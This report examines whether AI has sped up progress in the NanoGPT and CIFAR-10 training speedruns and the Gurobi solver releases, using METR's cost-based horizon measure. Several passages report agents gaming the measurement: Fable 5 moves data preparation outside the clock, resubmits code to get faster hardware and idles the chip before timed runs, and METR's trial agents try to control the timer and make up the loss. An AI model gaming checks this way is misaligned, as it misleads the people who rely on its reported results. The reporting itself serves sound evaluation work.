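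The change that worked came from a published paper. It removes from each token's attention result the part that only repeats information the network already has about that token. With the change in its original form, training narrowly missed the target loss. The students then let the network learn how strongly to apply the change in each place, applied it in more layers and shortened the training by 30 steps, which cut the record from 81.8 seconds to 81.2. djdumpling gives an unusually full account but doesn't say which ideas came from the language models, so an outsider can't tell how much the models contributed. Readers of the record list would not have known that AI was involved if the students had not written about their methods.

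Such help was probably common by 2026, but the change of pace is hard to attribute to it. Records became frequent just as ClassicLarry became active, which is enough to explain at least the first two months. Progress then slowed sharply in the spring of 2026, even though contestants had better AI models than in the autumn. AI may still have contributed a lot if the easy gains were running out.

### Baselines that go back to 2019

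A baseline from before the contest would avoid both the catch-up and the lull. The researchers Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach have estimated the total progress since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. METR reports that Whitfill's estimate is a factor of 707 and Gundlach's is about 75.

Whitfill estimates how much less time training would take on the same hardware, while Gundlach estimates the fall in cost. Whitfill therefore includes gains that make a chip do more operations per second, such as number formats with fewer digits and a faster method of computing attention. They nearly agree on the number of operations needed, which falls by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 27 to 41 over seven years. Whitfill's total then leaves a further factor of 17 to 26 for making better use of the chips, while Gundlach's leaves only 2 to 3.

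Part of the gap may come from how the comparisons divide the speedup between software and hardware. Chips like the H100 are much faster with short number formats than with long ones. A 2019 program that used long numbers would waste most of an H100's speed, so a comparison on that chip attributes the whole difference to the newer program. A comparison that starts from the 2019 cost and adjusts for cheaper chips may attribute some of it to hardware.

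The two estimates imply different baselines. Dividing Whitfill's total by the contest's 31-fold speedup leaves a factor of about 23 for the five years before the contest, while dividing Gundlach's leaves a factor of 2.4. Training time on fixed hardware would have halved every 13 months on Whitfill's estimate and every four years on Gundlach's. Progress from September 2025 to March 2026 was about twice as fast as the first baseline and seven times as fast as the second. But a contest concentrates effort on one small task, so progress would probably have sped up somewhat even without AI.

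Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026. This is close to Whitfill's number only by coincidence. Karpathy's figure uses a larger GPT-2 model and a different test, and it includes cheaper hardware, so it does not measure algorithmic progress alone.

### Ten thousand runs by AI agents

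In the spring of 2026, the company Prime Intellect let two AI agents work for two weeks on a related contest, the optimizer track, which Jordan also runs. It fixes the model and the data and counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants can change only the optimizer, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate. Each step can take any amount of time, so the results can't be compared directly with the 81-second record.

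Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 H200 hours. The two agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Standard Muon needs 3,500 steps, and Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* gives 3,225 as the best public record at the start. The table shows the fewest steps each agent reached in each session.

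| Session | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,100 | 3,205 |
| New ideas only | no improvement | no improvement |
| Second | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | 2,930 | 2,950 |

The best human result had meanwhile fallen to 2,990 steps, so the agents finished 2% ahead. They were good at tuning settings and combining techniques but poor at finding new ones. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be novel, neither agent improved on the baseline.

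Much of the agents' progress depended on people competing at the same time. Both agents' final programs contained Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published. Claude Code had stopped working, and it found the variant only because it checked the public submissions again after Prime Intellect restarted it. By the third session human contestants had overtaken the agents, which regained the lead by building on the humans' work.

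The agents were not fully autonomous, since Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or redirect the search. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for instructions despite orders not to, and lost about 22 hours that way in the first session. Codex rarely stopped, but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Both tended to add components without testing whether the old ones still helped. When Claude Code was made to remove useless parts, it saved about 20 steps, a third of its final lead.

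Newer models did better in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a follow-up with 18 models and 153 runs of up to eight days. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* puts Opus 5 second with 2,920 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 third with 2,930. By then a human contestant had claimed a record of 2,600 steps. Plushcap's summary of the study, also titled *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, notes that the leading models generally found known techniques and no fundamentally new methods.

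Most of the progress in the main NanoGPT contest came from importing or adapting known techniques. A model that is good at finding and combining such techniques could therefore speed up a record series considerably, until it ran out of published ones to try.

### The CIFAR-10 contest

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as birds and trucks. Contestants try to train a network to 94% accuracy on the test pictures as fast as possible on a single Nvidia A100 chip. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) started the current line of records. Jordan later reduced the time to 2.59 seconds with the help of Muon (*CIFAR-10 Airbench*). Many of Muon's details came from experiments on this contest.

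Hiverge's AI system then cut the record by about 23%, to 1.98 seconds, which was the newest record the organisers had acknowledged by August 2026. This was a large step, unlike the system's 1.2% gain in the NanoGPT contest, but it was similar to the previous human improvement, Jordan's 21%.

A later claim of 1.828 seconds shows how far an AI system's own account of a record can mislead. Fulcrum, a group developing a benchmark for AI research, describes the claim in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Fulcrum gave Fable 5 the Hiverge program and let it make five attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The main improvement was to train first on images of 24 × 24 pixels, then 28 × 28, and finally the full 32 × 32. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the full-size ones, so the early steps take less compute. Contestants in other image-recognition races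 had used the technique for years, but nobody had published it for this one.

After the five attempts, the timings Fable received as it worked showed a 22% improvement over Hiverge's program. Much of this came from exploiting the rules. Fable moved part of the data preparation to before the clock started, resubmitted identical code to try to get a faster machine, and left the chip idle for 60 seconds before each timed run so that it would be cooler. Fulcrum removed such tricks from the best attempt, ran the resulting program 200 times, and found that a 7.6% improvement remained.

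Two other models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could not improve on Hiverge's program. Opus listed training on smaller images as an idea but incorrectly attributed it to an existing record. When Fulcrum started both models from Jordan's older program, they cut its measured time by about 23%, mostly by shortening a training schedule that Fulcrum had deliberately made too long.

The organisers had not acknowledged the 1.828-second claim by August, and METR concluded that neither recent AI result was an exceptionally large improvement by the contest's historical standards. There have been too few records since 2024 to tell whether the rate of improvement has changed.

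## AI agents set to work on the NanoGPT speedrun

A list of records doesn't show how many attempts failed or what the successful ones cost. Researchers can measure both by giving an AI agent the program behind a known record and a fixed budget, then timing the program it produces. METR proposed doing this with the NanoGPT speedrun in April 2026 and published runs by six models in July. With a budget of $10,000, the best model made the program about 1.5% faster.

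### Reproducing records that people had already set

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, ran an earlier version of the experiment. They made 19 tasks out of the contest's first 21 records. In each task, an agent started from one record's program and tried to match the next record. Its score was

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

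Record 12, for example, cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, so an agent that got down to 6.1 minutes would have scored about one half.

The four models, all from early 2025, did badly. When they had to find the improvement themselves, none recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40% when given a pseudocode description of the change (an outline of the program in semi-plain language), and at most 46% when given two further descriptions. Later records were harder to reproduce than early ones. Mistakes also accumulated when o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

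Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* (2026) gave newer agents no descriptions. According to Prime Intellect, the agents had about 2.7 days on one eight-chip machine. They recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made in five months, and used most of their computation to tune settings.

These scores don't account for cost. An agent that recovers a tenth of people's progress at a hundredth of the cost makes ten times as much progress per dollar.

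### The expenditure horizon

METR therefore measures an agent by its expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, human experts achieve more for the same money. To find the horizon, an analyst plots improvement against money spent for both the agent and the humans, starting from the same program. The human curve is roughly a straight line over a short stretch. The agent's curve rises steeply and then flattens, as in the apple-picking model, and the horizon is where it falls below the human line.

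Suppose people deliver a 1% gain for every $2,500 spent. An agent finds 1% in its first $500, another 0.2% by the time it has spent $3,000, and nothing after that. People would also have gained 1.2% for $3,000, so the horizon is $3,000. A sensible company would switch to people much sooner, because the agent's last $2,500 bought only 0.2%. If the company stops the agent at $500, it saves $2,000, because the same 1% gain would have cost $2,500 in human labour.

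The horizon exists only if agents run out of ideas faster than people do. If an agent's curve stayed above the human line at every budget, the two would never cross. METR notes that if this were true across AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

### What a 1% gain costs people

To set a human baseline, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had set about 30% of the contest's 82 records, and asked about six records in detail. The six took 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. The hours varied a lot, with one record taking 5 hours for a 1.3% gain and another taking 25 hours for 0.7%. Most of the hours went into ideas that failed.

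METR also had Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussion behind every record and estimate the hours each took. By its estimates, a 1% gain took about 10 hours. But failed experiments leave few traces in the code, and the model estimated about 7 hours for one record that had taken 40. The contributors' total for the six records was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1% gain, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

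The correction is uncertain because it is based on only six records. Its 95% range runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost of a 1% gain between $1,600 and $3,900. The true cost could be even higher, because the estimate leaves out some of the work. One contributor reported about 500 hours of general thinking and chatting over the year, which METR didn't count. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the average record in the interviews took. The estimate also excludes the work of researchers whose papers the contestants borrowed from.

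A 1% gain seemed to cost about as much when training took 3 minutes as when it took 1.5. This would put β, the research formula's measure of how quickly improvements get harder to find, close to zero, compared with 0.48 for Stockfish. METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range of training times.

### The runs and what survived re-checking

METR's agents started from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model fees and chip rental, and had four machines with eight H100 chips each. The harness, the software around the model, let it run experiments in parallel and prompted it to keep working, because agents often declared themselves finished early. The harness also prevented the agent from altering the timer or the loss calculation. METR added these protections after agents in trial versions had tried to control the clock,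 load an already trained model or make up the loss.

Random variation was harder to guard against. An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was just lucky. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants in its run. If each measured time had a typical random error of 0.3%, the fastest of 650 variants with no real effect on speed would look about 0.9% faster than the original. METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

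This re-validation showed that all the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 was noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 was the best, with a real gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

METR then asked the contest's maintainer which changes would be good enough to merge into the official program. The table shows the largest ones, with the gains the agents measured during their runs.

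| Agent | Change | Gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule with a larger share for the final stage | 0.6–0.8% | Merge |
| Opus 4.8 | Narrower attention in the final stage | 0.6% | Merge, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the planned end until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | Merge |
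| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the network just before the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of the training text | 0.4% | Merge |

Including some smaller changes, these gains total about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.6% for GPT-5.5, so re-validation removed between a quarter and two-fifths of even the best agents' apparent gains. Fulcrum's audit in the CIFAR-10 contest removed far more, but most of that came from cheating on the measurement.

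The two rejected changes do make training reach the 3.28 target sooner, but the agents had fitted them so closely to it that they would be of little use for anything else. The maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable, such as freezing weights late in training. The maintainer also called GPT-5.5's faster data loading the "coolest one" of the batch and described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs".

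The maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was fit to merge. That leaves gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, which would have cost about $2,250 and $1,250 for people to produce at METR's price.

AI's earlier contributions to the contest typically produced gains of this size. In *Aster* (2026), the AI system of that name cut the program's running time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, a gain of 1.6%. By the time its work entered the official history, other contestants had cut the record to 92.1 seconds, and the entry that credits Aster lowered it by only 0.5%.

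### How the horizon depends on the human price

Because the price of human work is so uncertain, METR recalculated the horizons with a lower price and a higher one. Dividing each horizon by the price used to calculate it gives the gain the agent had made when people caught up.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | Gain at that point | GPT-5.5's horizon | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
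| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

A tenfold change in the price changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR argues that the ranking of the models is more robust than the dollar figures, but at the lowest price GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. The gains are steadier and hardly change at the two higher prices, because the agents' curves have flattened by then. The $14,400 figure is also more than any agent spent, so it depends on the assumption that Opus 4.8's curve would have stayed flat beyond $10,000.

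The most informative result is that Opus 4.8's gains levelled off. It gained 1.3% with its first $3,300 and only about 0.2 points more with the remaining $6,700. People would have gained another 2.7% with that $6,700.

### Limits of the experiment

The harness wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents always had 32 chips and used them freely. The two contributors in the interviews had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, mostly using one chip at a time. A more economical harness would make the agents look better at small budgets, but it could not raise Opus 4.8's horizon much. If people charge $2,500 per 1%, an agent that stops at 1.5% can't have a horizon above $3,750, even if it spends almost nothing to get there.

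The agents may have already seen some of the ideas behind past records. In earlier runs that started from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and then used an idea from record 14, so METR discarded those runs as evidence. No model showed any knowledge of the records after number 78. But developers may train their models on this contest, which would make agents look better early in a run. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does. Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes runs on a single H100, so OpenAI at least uses the contest as a test.

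Starting from a recent record also has a drawback. Record 78 already included the work of earlier AI systems, which had presumably found some of the easier improvements. An older starting point would have left more for the agents to find, but they would have been more likely to already know the improvements that came later.

A bigger gap is that METR tested agents alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant. People who know when to use an agent should do better than either people or agents alone, though Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that people working with AI can do worse than people without it. METR would like to compare contestants with and without AI help, but such an experiment is difficult to organise. Without that comparison, small horizons for agents alone don't rule out a large effect of AI on the record series.

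### What record 78 still left to find

The record has since fallen much further than the agents' results suggest. According to the list in Brunborg (2026), *N-gram hinted language modeling*, mostly small gains brought it from 85.56 seconds to 67.56. A bundle of changes then cut it to 39.9 seconds, and on 28 October 2026 Brunborg reported 6.7 seconds. The spring slowdown was therefore temporary. Between late May and late October the record time fell by a factor of 12, with nearly all of the improvement coming from the last two steps.

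Brunborg's program uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow which short sequences in 37 billion tokens of text. The program passes the most common continuations to the model as hints, and the model learns how much weight to give them. Most of the gain comes from standard short phrases and ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements, but the hints also help with quotations that are too rare for the model to learn.

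At $2,500 per 1%, cutting the time from 85.56 seconds to 6.7 should have cost about $630,000. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest up to April 2026 cost $250,000. Contestants probably didn't do two and a half times as much work in the following seven months, so the $2,500 figure is probably reasonable for small refinements but not for a single very good idea. METR had warned that its method suits problems where progress is regular. If people occasionally make very large gains, the average return to human work is higher than a straight-line estimate, and the agents' true horizons are shorter. Contestants may also have had help from AI with these records.

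### Newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR's study covers only models older than Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Prime Intellect's August runs on the optimizer track included all three, along with the two best models from METR's study. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The table shows how much of this gap they closed.

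| Model | After one day | By the end | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

The runs differ in length, so the first column is the fairer comparison. Two runs of the same model typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart, or 8% of the gap. Fable 5 and Opus 5 differed by less than that, but both were well ahead of Opus 4.8, which METR had found to be the best of the six models it tested. Fable 5 doubled its first-day gain over the following week.

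The models mostly found the same ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the program, and removed parts that had stopped helping. This is an advance, because the weakest models METR tested had ruined their runs by mistaking noise for improvement. Prime Intellect did not estimate the cost of the gains humans had made on this track, so its results can't be converted into horizons.

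By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were also warning, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities were getting harder to measure. Giving agents a larger budget doesn't reliably reveal what they can do. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents, among them GPT-6 Astra, each had up to 1,000 chip-hours to train a language model, and the amount they used was almost uncorrelated with their progress on benchmarks (−0.01). Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 chip-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000. However, the ten agents differ in ability, so the comparison doesn't show what any one of them would have gained by using more.

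## Gurobi's reported speedups and independent checks on solvers

Solver companies pay people to improve the same program year after year and time each version against the one before, so their records depend less on who has free time than speedrun records do. But the company doing the timing also sells the product. METR used Gurobi's figures for one of its seven series and found no acceleration up to the end of 2025. But one of those figures seems to come from the wrong row of a table, and in November 2026 Gurobi released a version with an unusually large gain.

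### What the solver does

Suppose a workshop makes cabinets, which earn $500 each, and desks, which earn $400. A cabinet takes 6 hours of carpentry and 1 hour of painting, and a desk takes 4 and 2. The workshop has 24 hours of carpentry and 6 hours of painting available. With x cabinets and y desks, the problem is to

maximise 500x + 400y, with 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6.

If x and y can be fractions, this is a linear program (LP), which is fairly easy to solve. The best plan is 3 cabinets and 1.5 desks, for $2,100. But desks have to be sold whole, and rounding down to one desk brings in $1,900, less than the $2,000 from four cabinets and no desks. A problem in which some or all of the quantities must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer program (MIP). In business, the whole numbers often stand for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse.

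A solver can find the right plan by branching. It first solves the linear program, which shows that no plan can earn more than $2,100. Then it splits the problem into two cases, one with at least two desks and one with at most one. The best plan in the first case is two of each, for $1,800. In the second case it is 3⅓ cabinets and one desk, for about $2,067, so the solver splits that case again. The workshop can earn $1,900 with at most three cabinets and $2,000 with at least four. The solver has therefore proved, by solving five linear programs, that the best plan is four cabinets.

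A better method needs only two. Adding an eighth of the carpentry limit to a quarter of the painting limit gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y has to be a whole number, it can't be more than 4. The solver adds x + y ≤ 4 as a third limit, which rules out the plan with half a desk without losing any whole-number plan. The linear program then gives four cabinets and no desks straight away. An extra limit of this kind is called a cut.

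Real problems can have a million limits or more, and the number of branches can grow exponentially, so good cuts can let a solver finish in a minute when it would otherwise never finish. Most single improvements are small. *What's New in Gurobi 11.0* (Xue, 2024) describes a new family of cuts that made the solver 0.5% faster overall and 1.2% faster on hard problems. It cites a 2001 paper and a 2009 thesis for these cuts, so Gurobi, like the NanoGPT contestants, gets some of its speed from published ideas.

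### From run times to a percentage

Gurobi measures a speedup by running the old and new versions on the same machine and the same test problems. It then has to combine thousands of run times into one number. A simple example has three problems and a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Problem | Old version | New version | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 5 s | 2 |
| B | 200 s | 250 s | 0.8 |
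| C | not solved in time, counts as 100,000 s | 4,000 s | 25 |

The old version never finished problem C, so its true time is unknown. Under a rule called PAR-10, an unsolved problem counts as ten times the time limit. If one simply added up the times, the new version would come out 23.6 times as fast, almost entirely because of C. The geometric mean gives every problem the same weight. It multiplies the three speedups and takes the cube root:

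(2 × 0.8 × 25)^(1/3) = 3.4

The penalty has a big effect on the result. If C counted as 10,000 seconds, its speedup would be 2.5 and the overall figure only 1.6. The old version might have needed 11,000 seconds or a year to solve C, and PAR-10 gives both the same score.

Gurobi usually publishes two percentage speedups, one for all test problems that take more than a second and one for hard problems, which take more than 100 seconds. A speedup of 13% means the new version is 1.13 times as fast, which shortens the run time by 11.5%.

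### The releases up to 2025

The table lists the gains on mixed-integer programs for seven releases, each about a year apart. The first three rows come from Gurobi's announcement of version 9.0, Gu's *Gurobi 9.1 Performance* (2020) and Gurobi's *9.5 launch Presentation* (2021).

| Version | Released | Gain on all problems | Gain on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | November 2019 | 18% | 26% |
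| 9.1 | October 2020 | 5% | 10% |
| 9.5 | November 2021 | 15% | 27% |
| 10.0 | November 2022 | 13% | 24% |
| 11.0 | November 2023 | 8.6% | 12.4% |
| 12.0 | November 2024 | 13.1% | 18.9% |
| 13.0 | November 2025 | 8.2% | 15.9% |

METR lists gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% for Gurobi's last four releases. The first three match Gurobi's figure for version 10.0, Xue's for 11.0 and Gurobi's for 12.0. For the fourth, version 13.0, Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* reports a gain of 8.2% on mixed-integer programs and, in the row directly above, 0.6% on linear ones. METR's series is about mixed-integer programming, so METR almost certainly took its figure from the wrong row.

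The error changes the total from 1.4 to 1.5:

1.13 × 1.086 × 1.131 × 1.006 = 1.40

1.13 × 1.086 × 1.131 × 1.082 = 1.50

On hard problems the four releases together made the solver 1.92 times as fast.

METR's conclusion still holds after the correction. The gains on all problems averaged 12.5% a year over the first three releases in the table and 10.7% over the last four. On hard problems, the average fell from 20.7% to 17.7%. If anything, progress was slowing slightly, and it was far below the yearly doubling that Grace once reported for some of these solvers. Progress in 2025 was fairly normal, although the wrong figure makes it look as though it had almost stopped by then.

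A bigger weakness is that all four releases came out before January 2026, the breakpoint METR had chosen, so the series could not have shown a change of pace after that date. METR did note that the 2026 release might bring a large speedup.

### Version 14.0

Gurobi's *What's New* reports that version 14.0, released in November 2026, is 26% faster than 13.0 on mixed-integer programs and 22 to 24% faster on linear programs with the three main methods. This time Gurobi gives only one column of figures and doesn't say whether it covers all problems or only hard ones.

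The figures seem to cover all problems, since a footnote describes them as averages over a large internal library of real-world models. But a year earlier Gurobi advertised version 13.0 as about 16% faster, and that figure was for hard problems. The comparison with earlier releases depends heavily on whether the new figures cover all problems or only hard ones. The table applies the t-test from the worked example of yearly releases, with the seven releases from 2019 to 2025 as the baseline.

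| If the 26% covers | Average gain, 2019–2025 | Standard deviation | t for version 14.0 | t needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 11.6% | 4.5 points | 3.0 | 2.45 |
| Hard problems only | 19.2% | 6.7 points | 0.9 | 2.45 |

If the figure covers all problems, version 14.0 has by far the largest gain of the eight releases, and the difference is statistically significant. If it covers only hard problems, the gain is the same as version 9.0's and slightly below version 9.5's.

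Even on the first reading, the result depends on where the baseline starts. Gurobi (2019) measured version 8.0 as 57% faster than version 7.0 on all problems, and Gurobi (2018) measured it as 16% faster than version 7.5. Version 7.5 must therefore have been about 35% faster than version 7.0 (1.57 / 1.16 = 1.35), which came out only nine months earlier. If the baseline includes versions 7.5 and 8.0, t falls to 1.2 and the 26% gain no longer stands out. MOSEK (2023), a competitor, also reported that a single release improved its mixed-integer solver by over 30%. Evidently, solvers could improve this much before AI was able to do much of the work.

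The gains of more than 20% on linear programs are more surprising, because version 13.0 was only 0.6% faster on those, or 3.9% on hard ones, and version 12.0 was between 2% and 5% faster, depending on the method. However, Gurobi had made similar gains in 2020 and 2021. In 2020, the dual simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, became 29% faster overall.

Gurobi doesn't credit AI with any of these speedups. Its release history lists specific new methods for version 14.0, including a parallel version of dual simplex, which can split work among several processor cores. It also lists a way to find good solutions to hard mixed-integer programs with PDHG, an algorithm for very large linear programs that Gurobi had introduced the year before. In Gurobi (2026), the press release for version 14.0, the company's technology chief, Oliver Bastert, stresses how many different parts of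 the solver improved at once and says that each needed its own innovations.

AI help for every programmer in the company might produce that kind of breadth, but so would hiring more people or finishing several long projects in the same year. A company has no particular reason to say how its engineers write code. It will also take several more yearly releases to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of improvement.

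### Why the total speedup went down

Gurobi also advertises how much faster each new version is than version 1.1, from 2009. This total speedup fell when version 14.0 came out, so it is a poor check on the yearly gains.

| Version | Speedup since 1.1 | Processor | Test problems | Problems used for the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 53x | Intel Xeon v3, 4 cores | 5,656 | 2,012 |
| 11.0 | 80x | Intel Xeon v5, 4 cores | 7,766 | 2,892 |
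| 12.0 (probably) | 91x | Intel Xeon v5, 4 cores | 8,273 | 3,076 |
| 13.0 | 92x | Intel Xeon v5, 4 cores | 9,423 | 3,517 |
| 14.0 | 84x | AMD EPYC, 8 cores | 9,391 | 3,370 |

The figures for 8.0 and 11.0 come from the 2019 presentation and from Xue. Gurobi published the 91x figure without naming a version, but the size of the test set puts it between 11.0 and 13.0. The 92x figure is from Gurobi's page for version 13.0, and the 84x figure is from Gurobi's *Solve Faster*.

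The numbers in the last column are much smaller than those in the column before it because Gurobi leaves out three groups of problems. For version 8.0, 2,012 problems remained after Gurobi dropped 410 on which the versions gave inconsistent answers, 1,493 that no version could solve and 1,741 that every version solved in under 100 seconds.

Gurobi's advertised total speedups don't match its reported yearly gains. Starting from 80x for version 11.0, the gains on hard problems imply about 95x for version 12.0 and 110x for version 13.0. Version 14.0 should then have reached about 139x, even if its 26% gain refers to hard problems, but Gurobi advertised only 84x.

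The change of machine probably explains much of the drop. Suppose version 1.1 needs 12,000 seconds for a problem on the old machine. That is over the time limit, so the problem counts as 100,000 seconds. If the new version needs 120 seconds, its speedup is 833. On a machine that is 1.5 times as fast, version 1.1 finishes in 8,000 seconds, which is within the limit, and the new version finishes in 80. The speedup falls to 100 because the penalty no longer applies, even though neither program has changed.

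Between versions 12.0 and 13.0 the machine stayed the same and the test set grew by 1,150 problems. The total rose by only 1%, while Gurobi's direct comparison showed a gain of 15.9% on hard problems. Progress since 2009 may have been smaller on the added problems. Or programmers may tune each release to the problems they have at the time, so that the gains look smaller when they later test the same versions on new problems.

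Some rules push the total up instead. A problem that no version can solve doesn't count, but once a new version solves it, the problem enters the comparison with a time of 100,000 seconds for every older version.

Totals from different years therefore can't be combined into a single series. Xue's presentation has a more consistent series, with eleven versions tested on the same machine and the same problems. Of the 4,928 problems that at least one version could solve, version 1.1 failed to solve 1,655 within the time limit. Version 6.0 (2014) failed on 939, version 8.0 (2018) on 385 and version 11.0 (2023) on 173. These declines are equivalent to halving the number of failures roughly every seven years until 2014, every 2.7 years from 2014 to 2018, and every 4.8 years from 2018 to 2023.

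The pace of improvement more than doubled around 2015 and later slowed again. An analyst who found the same pattern ten years later would be tempted to credit AI. The recent slowdown may be even larger than it appears, because the count overstates how well the newest version does. An older version had solved each of the 173 problems that version 11.0 couldn't, and the count leaves out problems that no version could solve.

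### Checks from outside the company

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, by Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), covers the longest period of any comparison by researchers. They estimated that algorithms for mixed-integer programs became about 50 times as fast over the two decades, while computers became about 20 times as fast. A factor of 50 is about 22% a year, somewhat more than Gurobi's average gain on hard problems since 2019. Koch and colleagues thought even the factor of 50 understated the progress, because modern solvers need only seconds for many problems that the old ones couldn't solve in any reasonable time.

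MIPLIB, a public library of mixed-integer programs, keeps a record that doesn't depend on vendors' own timings. Some of its problems are open, meaning nobody has proved which solution is best. When someone sends in a better solution, the maintainers check it and add it to the next version of the solution file. METR counted 28 versions of the file, with hundreds of improved solutions and a smaller number of first solutions and proofs. None of the entries mentions AI, but contributors don't describe their methods consistently enough for anyone to count AI's contributions.

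The log had the most entries in late 2019 and early 2020, and the rate has not risen since. This is weak evidence about algorithms, because the current edition of the library dates from 2017 and people naturally find the easy improvements in the first few years after a collection appears. Contributors can also find a better solution by running an old solver for longer or on a bigger computer, so the log mixes algorithmic progress with the use of more computing power.

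Time to a proven best solution is also only one way to judge a solver. A company planning tomorrow's deliveries may accept a good plan after five minutes without waiting for proof that it is the best. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) introduces MIPfeas, a benchmark that uses the primal integral, a measure devised by Berthold. The primal integral adds up, over the whole run, how far the solver's best solution so far is from the best known one, counting the distance as 100% until the solver finds its first solution.

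Suppose one solver finds a solution within 10% of the best after 10 seconds and the best one after 60. Its primal integral is 10 × 100% + 50 × 10% = 15 seconds. Another solver finds nothing for 30 seconds and then finds the best solution, so its primal integral is 30 seconds. Lower is better, so the second solver scores worse even though it reaches the best solution in half the time. Version 14.0's new PDHG method is meant to find good solutions to hard problems early, so a comparison based only on solving times could understate its benefit.

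The most useful outside check on Gurobi would have been the benchmarks that Hans Mittelmann has run at Arizona State University for more than twenty years. He runs competing solvers on the same machine and compares the shifted geometric means of their solve times. This method adds a fixed number of seconds to each time before averaging, so that an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds counts for less than one from 1,000 to 2,000.

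But the main vendors have left Mittelmann's benchmarks. According to *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, IBM and FICO demanded the removal of the results for their solvers, CPLEX and XPRESS, after a dispute over something Gurobi did at a 2018 conference. Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, and another solver, MindOpt, followed that December. The benchmarks therefore can't show whether Gurobi 14.0 is 26% faster on problems that the company didn't choose.

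Mittelmann has continued to benchmark the remaining solvers. His *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* gives 2025 results for 240 MIPLIB problems, the largest with about 1.5 million constraints. Two solvers, COPT and OPTV, each solved 218 within two hours, while the open-source solvers HiGHS and SCIP solved 157 and 128. OPTV was about 7.5 times as fast as HiGHS on average. HiGHS would need more than ten years to close that gap by getting 20% faster each year. A weaker solver could make large gains by catching up, with or without AI, much as the early NanoGPT contestants did.

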